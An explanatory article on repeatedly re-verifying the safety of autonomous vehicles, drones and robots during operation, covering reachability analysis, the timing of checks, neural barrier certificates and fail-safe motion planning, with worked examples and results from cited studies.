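# Repeated safety verification of autonomous systems during operation

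## What does it mean to verify a system again while it is running?

Re-verification means repeating a formal safety check on an autonomous system while it operates. Each check starts from the system's current estimated state and covers a short period ahead. An autonomous system is one whose software makes decisions without human control, such as a driverless car, a drone, or a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Engineers can prove much about such a system before deployment, but a proof covers only the conditions they include in it, and others arise during operation. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap". Re-verification narrows that gap by starting every check from fresh measurements, though the check still runs on a model.

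### What a proof of safety needs

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) defines formal verification as the use of mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a system is correct with respect to a formal specification. For safety, the specification is usually that the system must never enter certain states. The verifier, the program that carries out the check, needs a model (equations or rules that determine how the system's state can change), a set of possible starting states, and a set of unsafe states, such as every position inside a wall. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes two possible results. The verifier produces either a proof that no run from the starting states reaches an unsafe state, or a witness, which is a specific run that does.

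Such a proof can come from model checking, theorem proving or reachability analysis. A model checker, as Luckcuck describes it, automatically examines every state of a model, which becomes difficult when the number of states grows very large. Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps and can handle infinitely many states, but it usually needs a person's help. When Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground rover keeps its distance from obstacles, their software completed 85% of the proof steps automatically, but a car in traffic cannot wait for a person to complete the rest. Althoff and Dolan (2014) used reachability analysis instead in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, and tested it in drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

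Reachability analysis covers more than simulation does. A simulation follows one future, with one starting state and one sequence of gusts and steering errors. There are infinitely many such futures, and Althoff and Dolan point out that a finite number of runs cannot guarantee anything about the rest. Even simulating only the extreme cases takes 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁺ᵒ runs for a system with n state variables, m inputs and o uncertain parameters. Their car model has seven state variables, six disturbances and six sensor-noise terms, so it would need 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, runs. Those runs would still leave out inputs that vary over time, such as gusts that arrive in rhythm with the car's swaying.

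The reachable set is the set of all states the system could be in at a given time, given its model, its uncertain starting state and bounded disturbances. If that set never includes an unsafe state, then no run of the model is unsafe, and nobody has to list the runs to show this. *Verse* (2026), which describes a software tool for verifying scenarios with several moving agents, defines the safety verification problem as determining whether the reachable set ever intersects the unsafe set.

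### A robot and a wall

A robot is moving along a line at 2 m/s towards a wall 8 m away. Its sensors measure its position to within 0.1 m and its speed to within 0.1 m/s. In normal driving its acceleration can be anything between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s², and the verifier does not know which. After t seconds the robot is between −0.1 + 1.9t − 0.25t² and 0.1 + 2.1t + 0.25t² metres along the line. Every position in this interval is possible, so the interval is the exact reachable set of positions.

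Three seconds ahead, the interval runs from 3.35 to 8.65 m. The wall is inside it, so the result is "not shown to be safe". One second later, the robot measures its position again and is at 2.0 m, still moving at 2 m/s. The same future moment is now two seconds away, and its interval runs from 4.7 to 7.3 m, clear of the wall. The width has fallen from 5.3 to 2.6 m. Most of the first interval's width (4.5 m) came from the unknown acceleration, whose effect grows with the square of time. The second calculation has to allow for only two seconds of unknown acceleration, because the new measurement already includes the effect of the first second. Pek, Koschi and Althoff report the same effect in traffic in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. Many long-term plans that fail a check at first soon become safe, because new measurements reduce the uncertainty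 about what other road users may do.

Such a routine has a horizon, which is how far into the future one check covers, and a period, which is the time between the starts of two successive checks. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the example of setting the horizon to the time a vehicle needs to stop. With a horizon of two seconds, a period of one second and a robot that holds its speed, the first three checks come out as follows.

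| Check starts at | Measured position | Check covers up to | Possible positions at that time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.0 m | 2 s | 2.7 to 5.3 m | safe |
| 1 s | 2.0 m | 3 s | 4.7 to 7.3 m | safe |
| 2 s | 4.0 m | 4 s | 6.7 to 9.3 m | not shown to be safe |

After the third check, the robot should not carry on as before. If it has an emergency brake that slows it by 3 m/s², it can stop from 2.1 m/s in about 0.75 m, and it has at least 3.9 m available when it starts braking. A braking action like this, verified in advance and kept ready in case no new plan passes, is called a fallback manoeuvre. The example treats each check as instantaneous, but real checks take time, so the horizon has to be long enough to allow for it.

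Unlike the robot's interval, most reachable sets are hard to calculate exactly. For hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches such as a change of gear, *Divide and Conquer* (2017) notes that the reachability problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain the true one. Suppose the robot's verifier ignored how speed builds up and assumed that the robot might travel at any speed between 0.9 and 3.1 m/s for the whole two seconds. The second check would then return positions from 3.7 to 8.3 m. That interval contains the true one but overlaps the wall, so the verdict would change to "not shown to be safe" even though no run in the model hits anything.

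This error is always on the cautious side. A check is sound if it never returns "safe" when the model allows a violation. Over-approximation preserves soundness because if the larger set misses the wall, the smaller set inside it must miss it too. But if the larger set touches the wall, the smaller one may still miss it. *Divide and Conquer* points out that these techniques can therefore prove a model safe but cannot prove it unsafe, so a negative verdict has to be "not shown to be safe" rather than "unsafe". Soundness also applies only to the model. If the floor slopes and the robot can in fact gain speed at 0.8 m/s², the robot may hit the wall even though the check is sound.

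The larger set must be quick to compute but still tight enough to be useful. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, enclose the possible states of a model car in a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A trajectory can leave the box only through one of its faces, so the program calculates how fast states on each face could move outwards under the worst permitted disturbance, and moves that face accordingly. This keeps the box much tighter than applying the worst case to its whole interior would, and takes only about twice as much computation as simulating a single trajectory. Gould and colleagues add that reachable-set methods were historically too slow for planning on the move, so engineers used them offline.

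### Why the check moves into operation

One reason to verify a system during operation is that it can meet too many situations to check them all beforehand. Pek and colleagues consider a car on five lanes with ten other road users around it. They use four variables for each road user, three for each lane and eight for the car itself, 63 in all. Allowing twenty values for each variable gives about 10⁸² distinct situations, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Even ten values would give 10⁶³. Test driving is also impractical. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that it outperforms human drivers. This would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of non-stop driving, and would have to be repeated after each major software change.

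A car on the road faces one traffic situation at a time. Its sensors measure how many vehicles are nearby, where they are and how fast they are going, within some error. The remaining uncertainty is that measurement error and how everyone will behave over the next few seconds, and a verifier can cover both with bounded sets.

Henzinger and colleagues quantify how much checking is saved by verifying a system only along the path it takes. They use a certificate, a function that assigns a value to every state and proves the system safe if it meets certain conditions. The usual practice is to verify those conditions over the entire state space, which they call "expensive and wasteful". A simple way to check a condition to precision c is to test it at grid points c/L apart, where L is the most that the system or the certificate can change per unit of distance. Neither can then change by more than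 about c between neighbouring points. If the space has d dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, covering all of it takes about (L/c)ᵈ points, while covering a single path through it takes about L/c. With L/c = 100 and six dimensions, the whole space needs about a trillion points and the path needs about a hundred.

The comparison slightly understates the work of the runtime check because it counts only a path of roughly unit length. Nobody knows the path in advance, so the verifier has to cover a region containing every path the system might take within the horizon. If that region spans a tenth of the space in each of the six dimensions, it needs about a million grid points. This is still a millionth of the full grid, and a shorter horizon reduces it further, but the number of points again grows exponentially with d. The argument also applies to grids but not to every offline method. *From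 Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) points out that simulation-based methods and those that solve Hamilton-Jacobi equations scale exponentially with the number of continuous state variables, while many methods that propagate sets scale only polynomially. For these set-based methods, the stronger reason to wait until runtime is that the relevant starting state and surroundings do not exist yet at design time.

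A certificate valid over the whole state space covers an infinite run, but a check from the current state holds only up to its time horizon, so the system needs another check before then.

### Three activities under one name

"Runtime verification" most often means something weaker than any of this. Classically, a monitor reads events from a running system, or from its logs afterwards, and compares them with a rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, notes that this works even without a model of the system, which makes it useful for black boxes. The monitor has access only to the part of the run that has already happened, so it can return three results: the rule certainly holds, the rule is certainly broken, or it is too early to tell. For a rule such as "never touch the wall", the monitor can report a definite violation only once the collision has happened.

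A second activity is predicting a violation from the current state. In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) built a monitor that combines the events so far with a design-time model and examines every continuation the model still allows. Their test case is a rover that measures radiation at waypoints in a simulated nuclear store and must return to the entrance and abort its mission if a reading is orange or red. A classical monitor could detect the rover driving on to another waypoint after a red reading. The predictive monitor can report as soon as the red reading arrives that the rover will not complete its mission, because every continuation in the model ends in an abort. If the rover does something the model does not contain, the monitor returns a separate verdict, "rejected", because the assumptions behind its predictions no longer apply.

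This monitor reports a violation only when every continuation leads to one. A moving vehicle needs a stricter standard, because a single possible collision is enough to withhold the verdict "safe". In the terms of Ferrando and colleagues, only guaranteed satisfaction counts as a pass, and both "inevitable violation" and "still open" count as "not shown to be safe".

Some predictive monitors are further from proof. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, Ulus (2026) proposes rules with two parts. The recorded past determines which requirements apply now, and the monitor checks each trajectory predicted by the vehicle's planner against those requirements, so that the planner can discard the ones that fail. Checking thousands of candidates up to 30 seconds ahead takes a lot of computation. The check covers only the trajectories the planner generated, so it has the same limitation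 as simulation.

The third activity, which Althoff and Dolan call online verification, is to run a full proof again from the current state, over all behaviours within the stated bounds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, adds that it can also be used when no adequate model of the system exists at design time. It differs little from prediction, since the monitor for the nuclear rover also checks every future its model permits. From here on, "re-verification" means both prediction from the current state and renewed proof, but not monitoring that only checks past behaviour.

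The checks are either set-based or probabilistic. Set-based checks compute the reachable set, or an over-approximation of it, and return "safe" if that set contains no unsafe states up to the horizon. Probabilistic checks compute the probability of a stated event from a model with transition probabilities, and recompute it when runtime data change those probabilities. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) traces this approach through research on software that reconfigures itself. When either kind of check is too slow to run on every case, engineers may use a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator or the verifier, to pick the cases that most need checking.

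## When does a chain of short checks leave no gap?

The system keeps moving while the verifier runs a check, so part of the period the check covers has already passed when the verdict arrives. The remainder must cover the time until the next verdict. Each check therefore has to cover a longer period than the interval between checks. The extra time needed depends on how long a check takes and how much warning the system needs.

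### How far ahead each check must reach

Suppose checks start every e seconds and each takes c seconds. A check that starts at time t, from the state measured at t, gives its verdict at t + c, and the next verdict arrives at t + c + e. Until then, the system has only the first verdict to rely on. If the system needs h seconds' warning of any violation, for example because it takes h seconds to stop, the first verdict must still cover the next h seconds when the second verdict arrives. The horizon, measured from t, must therefore be at least c + e + h seconds.

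A horizon of e alone would leave c seconds of every period uncovered by any verdict. A horizon of c + e would close that gap, but a warning could then arrive at the moment of the violation.

Henzinger and colleagues require each check to cover a time of 2e + h. They assume that every check finishes within one period, so c is at most e, and c + e + h is at most 2e + h. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 3 s to stop, so h = 3 s. With a new check every 0.1 s, each check has to cover 3.2 s.

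Henzinger and colleagues prove by induction over the periods that this horizon is long enough. The claim is that at the start of every period, if all verdicts so far have been "safe", the verified stretch extends to h seconds past the end of that period. They assume this for the first period, so something else has to establish that the car's first 3.1 s are safe. Now suppose the claim holds at the start of some period. A new check begins then and covers 2e + h, which takes it to h seconds past the end of the following period. The check finishes before the current period ends. If the verdict is "safe", the claim holds for the next period as well. If not, the warning goes out by the end of the current period, and by the claim the verified stretch still has at least h seconds to run.

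Slower checks break the assumption that c is at most e. If the car's check takes 0.25 s, a single processor can start a new one only every 0.25 s, so the period grows to 0.25 s and the horizon to 3.5 s. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running checks in parallel, with a new thread starting at every control interval whether or not earlier checks have finished. The period then stays at 0.1 s, and the horizon is 0.25 + 0.1 + 3 = 3.35 s. Each check occupies its thread for two and a half periods, so the car needs three threads.

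| Thread | Check starts at | Verdict arrives at | Next verdict arrives at | Check covers up to | Warning left when the next verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 0.25 s | 0.35 s | 3.35 s | 3.0 s |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.35 s | 0.45 s | 3.45 s | 3.0 s |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.45 s | 0.55 s | 3.55 s | 3.0 s |
| 1 | 0.3 s | 0.55 s | 0.65 s | 3.65 s | 3.0 s |

If the designer had kept the 3.2 s horizon, the warning would have shrunk to 2.85 s, and the car would still have been moving at 0.75 m/s when the verified stretch ended.

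According to Henzinger and colleagues, the remedy works if the computation time stays constant. If it varies, c must be the longest time any check can take, because the old verdict has to hold until the next check finishes. Some designers fix that time in advance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) defines separate settings for the horizon ("reachtime") and the time allowed to compute the reachable set ("runtime").

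*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports outdoor flights of eight small quadrotors in which radio delays made c much harder to control. Every 0.5 s, each drone computes a box containing all the states it could reach within 4 s and broadcasts it. A drone that receives a box compares it with its own and brakes to a hover if the two overlap. The computation takes about 5 ms, but radio transmission brings the whole check to 500 to 520 ms on average. With c = 0.52 s and e = 0.5 s, the 4 s horizon leaves h = 2.98 s. A drone at its top speed of 10 m/s could stop in that time by braking at 3.4 m/s².

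In the second series of flights, however, the slowest broadcast took 2.77 s. That delay leaves the drone only 0.72 s of warning, so it would have to brake at about 14 m/s². The software does not guard against this case, because it treats a box as valid until its full 4 s have run out. The eight drones avoided every collision when the ground station ordered them all to the same point, but Phillips and colleagues had first chosen 4 s in a simulator without realistic radio delays or losses.

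### A satellite with an unproved certificate

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another in orbit and must stay within a region along the line of sight. The state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. The controller sets the thrust along each axis every 0.1 s.

The certificate in this experiment is a control barrier function, a function B of the state that is zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or positive, its rate of change plus α(B) must also be at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition lets B fall while it is positive but keeps it from falling below zero, so a system that starts with B at or above zero never reaches an unsafe state.

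For the robot approaching a wall 8 m away, with an emergency brake of 3 m/s², one such function is B = 8 − x − v²/6. This is the distance left to the wall minus the distance the robot needs to stop. At the start, with x = 0 and v = 2 m/s, B is about 7.3. If α(B) = B, the robot may hold its speed, which lowers B by 2 per second, until B falls to 2 and it has to begin slowing. Under full braking B stays constant, because both distances shrink at the same rate.

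A neural barrier function is a neural network trained to do the same job when nobody can write down a suitable formula. Training uses sample states, so the conditions may fail at states in between and still have to be verified. The networks here use rectified linear units, neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within a region of states that share the same pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is linear, so the conditions reduce to linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. Verification is difficult because there can be so many regions. A network with eight layers of 16 neurons has 2¹²⁸ conceivable patterns, even if most of them correspond to no actual state.

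Henzinger and colleagues first ran an offline verifier called SEEV on the entire state space of four networks.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Offline result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | safe | 50 s |
| 4 | 8 | safe | 253 s |
| 8 | 16 | none | stopped after two hours |
| 16 | 16 | unsafe | 6 s |

The largest network took the least time because one counterexample is enough to reject a certificate, whereas acceptance requires ruling out all of them.

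The monitor does much less work. At each step it computes a cone, an over-approximation of the states that the satellite could reach within the horizon under any permitted thrust. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the satellite carries on. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe state for a point where B is zero, which the satellite could not cross if B were a valid barrier function. It verifies the conditions in the region around that point and then in neighbouring regions, as far as the cone extends. If any condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

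The test used 323 traces, each from a random starting state. Both smaller networks passed on all 323 at every horizon. The 16-layer network, which the offline verifier had rejected, gave mixed results.

| Horizon | Traces with no violation found | Traces with a violation found | Average time per step (no violation / violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps (4 s) | 318 | 5 | 3.1 / 6.5 ms |
| 80 steps (8 s) | 292 | 31 | 3.3 / 5.7 ms |
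| 120 steps (12 s) | 255 | 68 | 3.7 / 6.5 ms |
| 160 steps (16 s) | 199 | 124 | 4.1 / 10.4 ms |
| 200 steps (20 s) | 142 | 181 | 4.4 / 8.9 ms |

The share of traces with a violation rises from under 2% to 56% because a longer horizon produces a larger cone, which includes more of the boundary where B is zero. A violation here means that the certificate's conditions fail somewhere in the cone, though the satellite might never go there. Henzinger and colleagues also take the same figures to show that an incorrect certificate can still be good enough for part of the state space. The monitor also found violations in the eight-layer network, on which the offline verifier had timed out.

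Across all configurations, the average time per step stayed below 16 ms, against a control interval of 100 ms. But the theorem holds only if every check finishes within the interval, which an average cannot establish. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can slow down when the satellite is near the boundary of the certified region, because the monitor may have to verify a large number of regions. A late verdict does most harm there, since a system already close to leaving the region may do so before the fail-safe response takes effect. The case study also uses a linearised model of the orbit. The method extends to nonlinear systems only where engineers have a suitable way to compute the cone and a suitable verifier.

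### From a warning to a fallback

A warning three seconds ahead helps only if the system can do something safe in those three seconds. The theorem covers only the run that the normal controller produces, so it does not establish this. A car that starts emergency braking is no longer on that run, and the last "safe" verdict covers the braking only if the verifier included hard braking among the possible inputs. In the example of the robot and the wall it did not, because the emergency brake is far stronger than anything in normal driving. This does not matter when there is only a wall ahead, but a car that swerves into the next lane to avoid an obstacle enters space that the check may never have covered.

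Researchers in motion planning rely on a verified fallback manoeuvre. In Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, the car begins this manoeuvre whenever no new plan passes the safety check, and continues it until the car stops or a new plan passes.

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* sketches the proof that this rule keeps a car safe indefinitely. Every plan the car may execute consists of a stretch of the planner's intended motion and a fallback manoeuvre that branches off from it. A plan passes only if both parts avoid every position that other road users could legally occupy and the fallback ends in a state that stays safe.

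The induction starts with the car standing still. If its first plan passes, it drives off. Otherwise it stays where it is, which is a verified fallback. Now suppose the car is executing a verified plan when the planner proposes the next one. The car switches to the new plan if it passes and otherwise continues with the old one, including its fallback. Either way the car is still on a verified plan, so the argument repeats for as long as it drives.

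The car from the timing example drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 100 m away. Every plan is to hold a constant speed for one more period (1.5 m) and then brake to a standstill (22.5 m). For simplicity, the car is a point and its measurements are exact.

| Plan starts at | Braking would start at | Car would stop at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.5 m | 75.0 m | 97.5 m | safe |
| 75.0 m | 76.5 m | 99.0 m | safe |
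| 76.5 m | 78.0 m | 100.5 m | not shown to be safe |

When the third plan fails, the car is still executing the second. It brakes at 76.5 m, as that plan specifies, and stops a metre short of the obstacle. If the obstacle moves away in the meantime, the next plan may pass, and the car can drive on without stopping.

The verifier checks each plan while the car is still driving the first part of the previous one. The time from the start of a check to the standstill at the end of the plan therefore consists of 0.1 s for the check, 0.1 s of intended driving and 3 s of braking. The total is 3.2 s, the same 2e + h as before.

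A late verdict has milder consequences here than in a monitor. If checking a new plan takes too long, the car treats the plan as unverified and brakes. Slow checks make the ride jerky, but the car still has a verified plan. Pek and colleagues also store the last verified fallback in redundant memory, so the car can carry it out even if the computer that runs the checks fails.

The weak point of the induction is the old plan, which the car falls back on one period or more after its check, without rechecking it. Gruber and Althoff show in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that a new measurement can only reduce the set of positions another road user might occupy at a given future moment, so a path that avoided the earlier set also avoids the new one. This holds only while the assumptions behind the sets remain true. If a driver breaks a rule that the model relied on, such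 as keeping to a lane, the old sets may be too small, and the stored fallback is no longer proven safe.

The proof of safety can also fail if an earlier check left out a road user. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, which doesn't cover people and vehicles hidden behind, for example, a parked lorry. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) handles these by keeping a set of the states that hidden road users could be in. The car updates this set as its view changes and plans a response in case a hidden road user emerges.

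### Where a fallback may end

A plan can avoid collisions up to its horizon but make a later one unavoidable. Suppose a 3.2 s plan ends with the car travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m behind a stationary lorry. The car needs 22.5 m to stop. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, therefore require the final state of a plan to be safe for an unlimited time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) gives the same reason for never executing a planner's proposal directly.

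Pek and Althoff define a state as safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. Because this definition is recursive, it needs a starting set of safe states, which they derive from traffic rules. If the vehicle ahead comes to a stop, standing still behind it in a place where stopping is allowed is safe for as long as the car stays there. They then work backwards from this starting set in small time steps. States from which the car can reach the set within one step without a collision are also safe, as are the states from which it can reach those in the same way.

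Computing all of these states is too slow for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that is quick to calculate. It contains every state in which the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, or has room to swerve into the next lane. For a car at speed v with braking power a and reaction time δ, behind a vehicle at speed v₁ that can brake at least as hard, at a₁, the safe distance is

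v²/(2a) − v₁²/(2a₁) + vδ.

If both cars drive at 15 m/s, the car behind brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.3 s and the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 22.5 − 14.1 + 4.5, or about 12.9 m. The car behind can end a fallback while still moving, as long as it keeps this gap. The set of states treated as safe has to err on the small side, unlike an over-approximated reachable set, because it must not contain any unsafe state.

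Control theorists apply the same idea to machines of all kinds by requiring a plan's final states to form a control-invariant set. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set in which every state has some permitted input that keeps the next state inside the set. A finite plan that ends there provides what *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) calls "infinite safety". In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a backup plan reaches such a set in N steps. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the system can follow the remaining N − 1 steps of the old one. If it continues to find none, the system follows the old plan into the set, where a controller already known to be safe takes over. The guarantee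 depends on the set being invariant, a condition that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) attaches to it. Stopping a car does not always meet this condition, because the place where it stops may not stay safe, as on a level crossing.

The choice of fallback also affects the horizon. A car that brakes gently at 2.5 m/s² takes 6 s to stop from 15 m/s instead of 3 s. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that comfortable fallbacks need longer predictions, which make the car more likely to behave too cautiously.

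### What each guarantee is worth

The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues guarantees that the certificate will hold along the system's current course for at least another h seconds. Fail-safe planning guarantees that the car always has a verified way to stay safe indefinitely. The second guarantee is stronger, and in the example of the stationary obstacle it also lets the car drive further. Suppose a monitor checks whether the car would hit the obstacle within 3.2 s (48 m) at its current speed. The first check to fail starts at 52.5 m, its result arrives by 54 m, and the car stops at 76.5 m or earlier. With a verified fallback, the car stopped at 99 m, because the planner reserves only the 22.5 m needed for braking, while the monitor has to reserve three seconds of driving at full speed.

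In other situations, a fallback can make a system more cautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot that has to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge on the way is a pocket in the side wall. One method, model predictive shielding, lets the robot proceed only if it could still turn back to the pocket after the next 0.1 s. With this method, the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal. A second method, gatekeeper, searches up to 10 s ahead for any later moment when switching to the fallback would work. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, then left and reached the goal. It followed its intended controller 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding.

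The induction still holds for gatekeeper because every plan it accepts ends in a safe final state. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, provided its search includes the next update. However, both methods check a plan by following a single predicted trajectory, so without added margins for disturbances they have the same weakness as any simulation. Kim and colleagues list dependence on the predictive model among the limitations.

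The monitor gives a weaker guarantee than fail-safe planning, but it needs only the measured states, a model and bounds on the control inputs, so engineers can attach it to a controller whose workings they cannot inspect. Fail-safe planning needs a planner that outputs each move before the system makes it, and a fallback for every move. With fail-safe planning, however, a car that has begun its fallback can resume normal driving as soon as a new plan passes, whereas the monitor's result stays negative after the first violation it finds.

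## How is a vehicle's next manoeuvre checked in every planning cycle?

A car that drives by the fail-safe rule switches to a new plan only if the plan passes a check. The check compares everywhere the car could be while following the plan with everywhere other road users could be at the same moments. If these regions never overlap, the car will not hit anyone as long as the other road users stay within the limits the check assumes. Althoff and Dolan developed this check for road vehicles.

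### From measurement to verdict

Each cycle begins with fresh measurements of every road user in view. The program uses these measurements and their error bounds to predict where each road user could go. The prediction has to cover everything other drivers might do, whereas motion planners usually assume the most likely behaviour, such as holding their speed. Suppose the only limit on another car is that its tyres cannot accelerate it by more than a in any direction. If it is now at position s with velocity v, t seconds later it must be somewhere in a disc centred at s + vt with radius ½at². The centre is where the car would be if it held its speed and direction. With a = 8 m/s², the value that Pek and colleagues use for vehicles, the radius is 4 m after one second and 100 m after five.

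Traffic rules make the set smaller. Drawing on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, Althoff and Dolan assume that other vehicles do not reverse in their lane, leave the road or enter a lane for oncoming traffic. Vehicles may still change between lanes that run in the same direction. Althoff and Dolan also assume that vehicles stop accelerating at a certain speed, which they set 20% above the speed limit in their tests because many drivers go a little too fast. The table shows the effect on a car that is now at 0 m and travelling at the speed limit of 20 m/s.

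| Time ahead | Positions with the acceleration limit only | Positions if the car also never reverses or exceeds 24 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 to 24 m | 16 to 23 m |
| 3 s | 24 to 96 m | 25 to 71 m |
| 5 s | 0 to 200 m | 25 to 119 m |

Computing the exact region a car could reach under all the rules at once is hard, so Althoff and Dolan compute two simpler regions and keep only the part they share. The first region's model limits the car's speed and acceleration along its lane but lets it be anywhere across the lane's width, which gives the front and rear edges. The second region's model limits how quickly the car can move sideways and keeps it on the road, which gives the left and right edges. Each region contains every position that the full set of rules allows, so their shared part does too. For the same reason, leaving out a traffic rule makes the check more cautious without making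 it unsound.

Next, the program computes the region that the car itself may occupy. No car follows its planned path exactly, because of wind, potholes and sensor errors. Althoff and Dolan compute the possible deviation for each plan rather than use a simpler fixed safety margin. A car can stray more than a metre from its path in a hard swerve, but much less when creeping between two parked vehicles. A margin wide enough for the swerve would stop the car from ever using the gap. They then add the size of the car's body to the deviation, allowing for errors in its heading. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide needs a strip 2.24 m wide if its heading may be off by 0.1 radians (about 6°).

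The last step is the test for overlap. Let O_ego(t) be the region the car may occupy at time t, O_b(t) the region that road user b may occupy, and t_h the horizon. Pek and colleagues state the condition for a collision-free plan as

O_ego(t) ∩ ⋃_b O_b(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to t_h.

The car's region must not share any point with the combined regions of all other road users at any moment up to the horizon. The car may still drive where another vehicle could have been a second earlier. Since a computer cannot test every instant, Althoff and Dolan divide the horizon into intervals of 0.01 s and compute regions that contain all positions during each interval, so the check cannot miss a collision between two tests. The plan must also keep the car on the drivable part of the road.

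The controller then carries out the new plan if it passes and keeps to the previous one if it does not.

### What "legal safety" promises

No plan can rule out every collision. A car standing in a traffic jam, for example, cannot prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. Althoff and Dolan therefore aim for legal safety, which means that the vehicle never causes a collision, although others may. A verified plan avoids collisions as long as all other road users follow the traffic rules assumed in the prediction.

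The program applies the rules to each road user separately and drops a rule for a road user once the sensors detect that user breaking it. If a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing, the prediction no longer confines that pedestrian to pavements and crossings. If a parked car's reversing lights come on, its predicted region extends backwards as well. Pek and Althoff add that if a collision happens, the vehicle's operator can use the verified plan to show that another road user broke the rules.

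### Test drives with a Cadillac

To compute where their own car could be, Althoff and Dolan used the bicycle model, a standard model in the design of stability control. It ignores roll and pitch, so one front wheel and one rear wheel are enough. The state has seven variables: position x and y, speed v, heading ψ, the rate at which the heading changes, the angle δ of the front wheel, and the slip angle β between where the car points and where it is moving. Four of the equations are simple:

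- ẋ = v cos(β + ψ)
- ẏ = v sin(β + ψ)
- v̇ = the commanded acceleration
- δ̇ = the commanded steering speed

The other equations determine the slip angle and the turning motion from the sideways forces on the tyres. Every equation can also include a disturbance that varies in any way over time within fixed bounds. In the tests, only the equations for slip and turning included one, to represent damaged tarmac. The model also includes the steering controller, because sensor errors, such as a position error of up to 6 cm, make it steer slightly wrong.

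These equations are nonlinear, which makes their reachable sets hard to compute. In each 0.01 s interval, the program replaces them with linear ones and enlarges the result by a bound on the error this causes. The bound and the reachable set depend on each other, so the program first guesses the error set by enlarging the one from the previous interval by a factor of 1.8. It then computes the reachable set and tests whether the actual error fits inside the guess. If it does not, the program stops and rejects the plan, because trying again with a larger guess would make it impossible to predict how long the check takes.

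The designers need to know in advance how long verification takes, because a new plan has to branch off from the old one at the point the car will have reached when verification finishes. On a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor, the program took 4.2 s to verify a manoeuvre lasting 7.5 s. At the test speed of 7.5 m/s, the new plan would therefore have to start 31.5 m further along the road. Computing the car's own reachable set took nearly all of this time, while predicting the other road users took a few hundredths of a second.

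The car was a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. At a former steelworks in Pittsburgh, it changed lanes and returned 27 times, 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The road was otherwise empty, and Althoff and Dolan simulated an obstacle in the car's lane and two other vehicles, because a failure with real ones could have caused a crash. They then varied the position and behaviour of an oncoming vehicle.

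| Oncoming vehicle | Result of the check | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| starts 110 to 120 m away and stays in its lane | safe | passes the obstacle |
| starts 85 to 95 m away and stays in its lane | not shown to be safe | keeps its old plan and stops behind the obstacle |
| starts 110 to 120 m away but leaves its lane after 5.9 s | a new braking plan is safe | stops before the other vehicle could reach it |

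In the last case, the program had assumed that the oncoming driver would stay in lane. Once the driver broke that rule, the predicted region spread across much of the Cadillac's lane, and the Cadillac had just enough room to stop.

The drives support the model only within narrow limits. The car held a constant speed because Althoff and Dolan had no access to the workings of its built-in cruise control. They built the starting set for the published computation from the states recorded at the beginning of all the runs, so they did that computation after the drives. They expected more variation in other places and weather, and left establishing disturbance bounds from extensive driving to future work.

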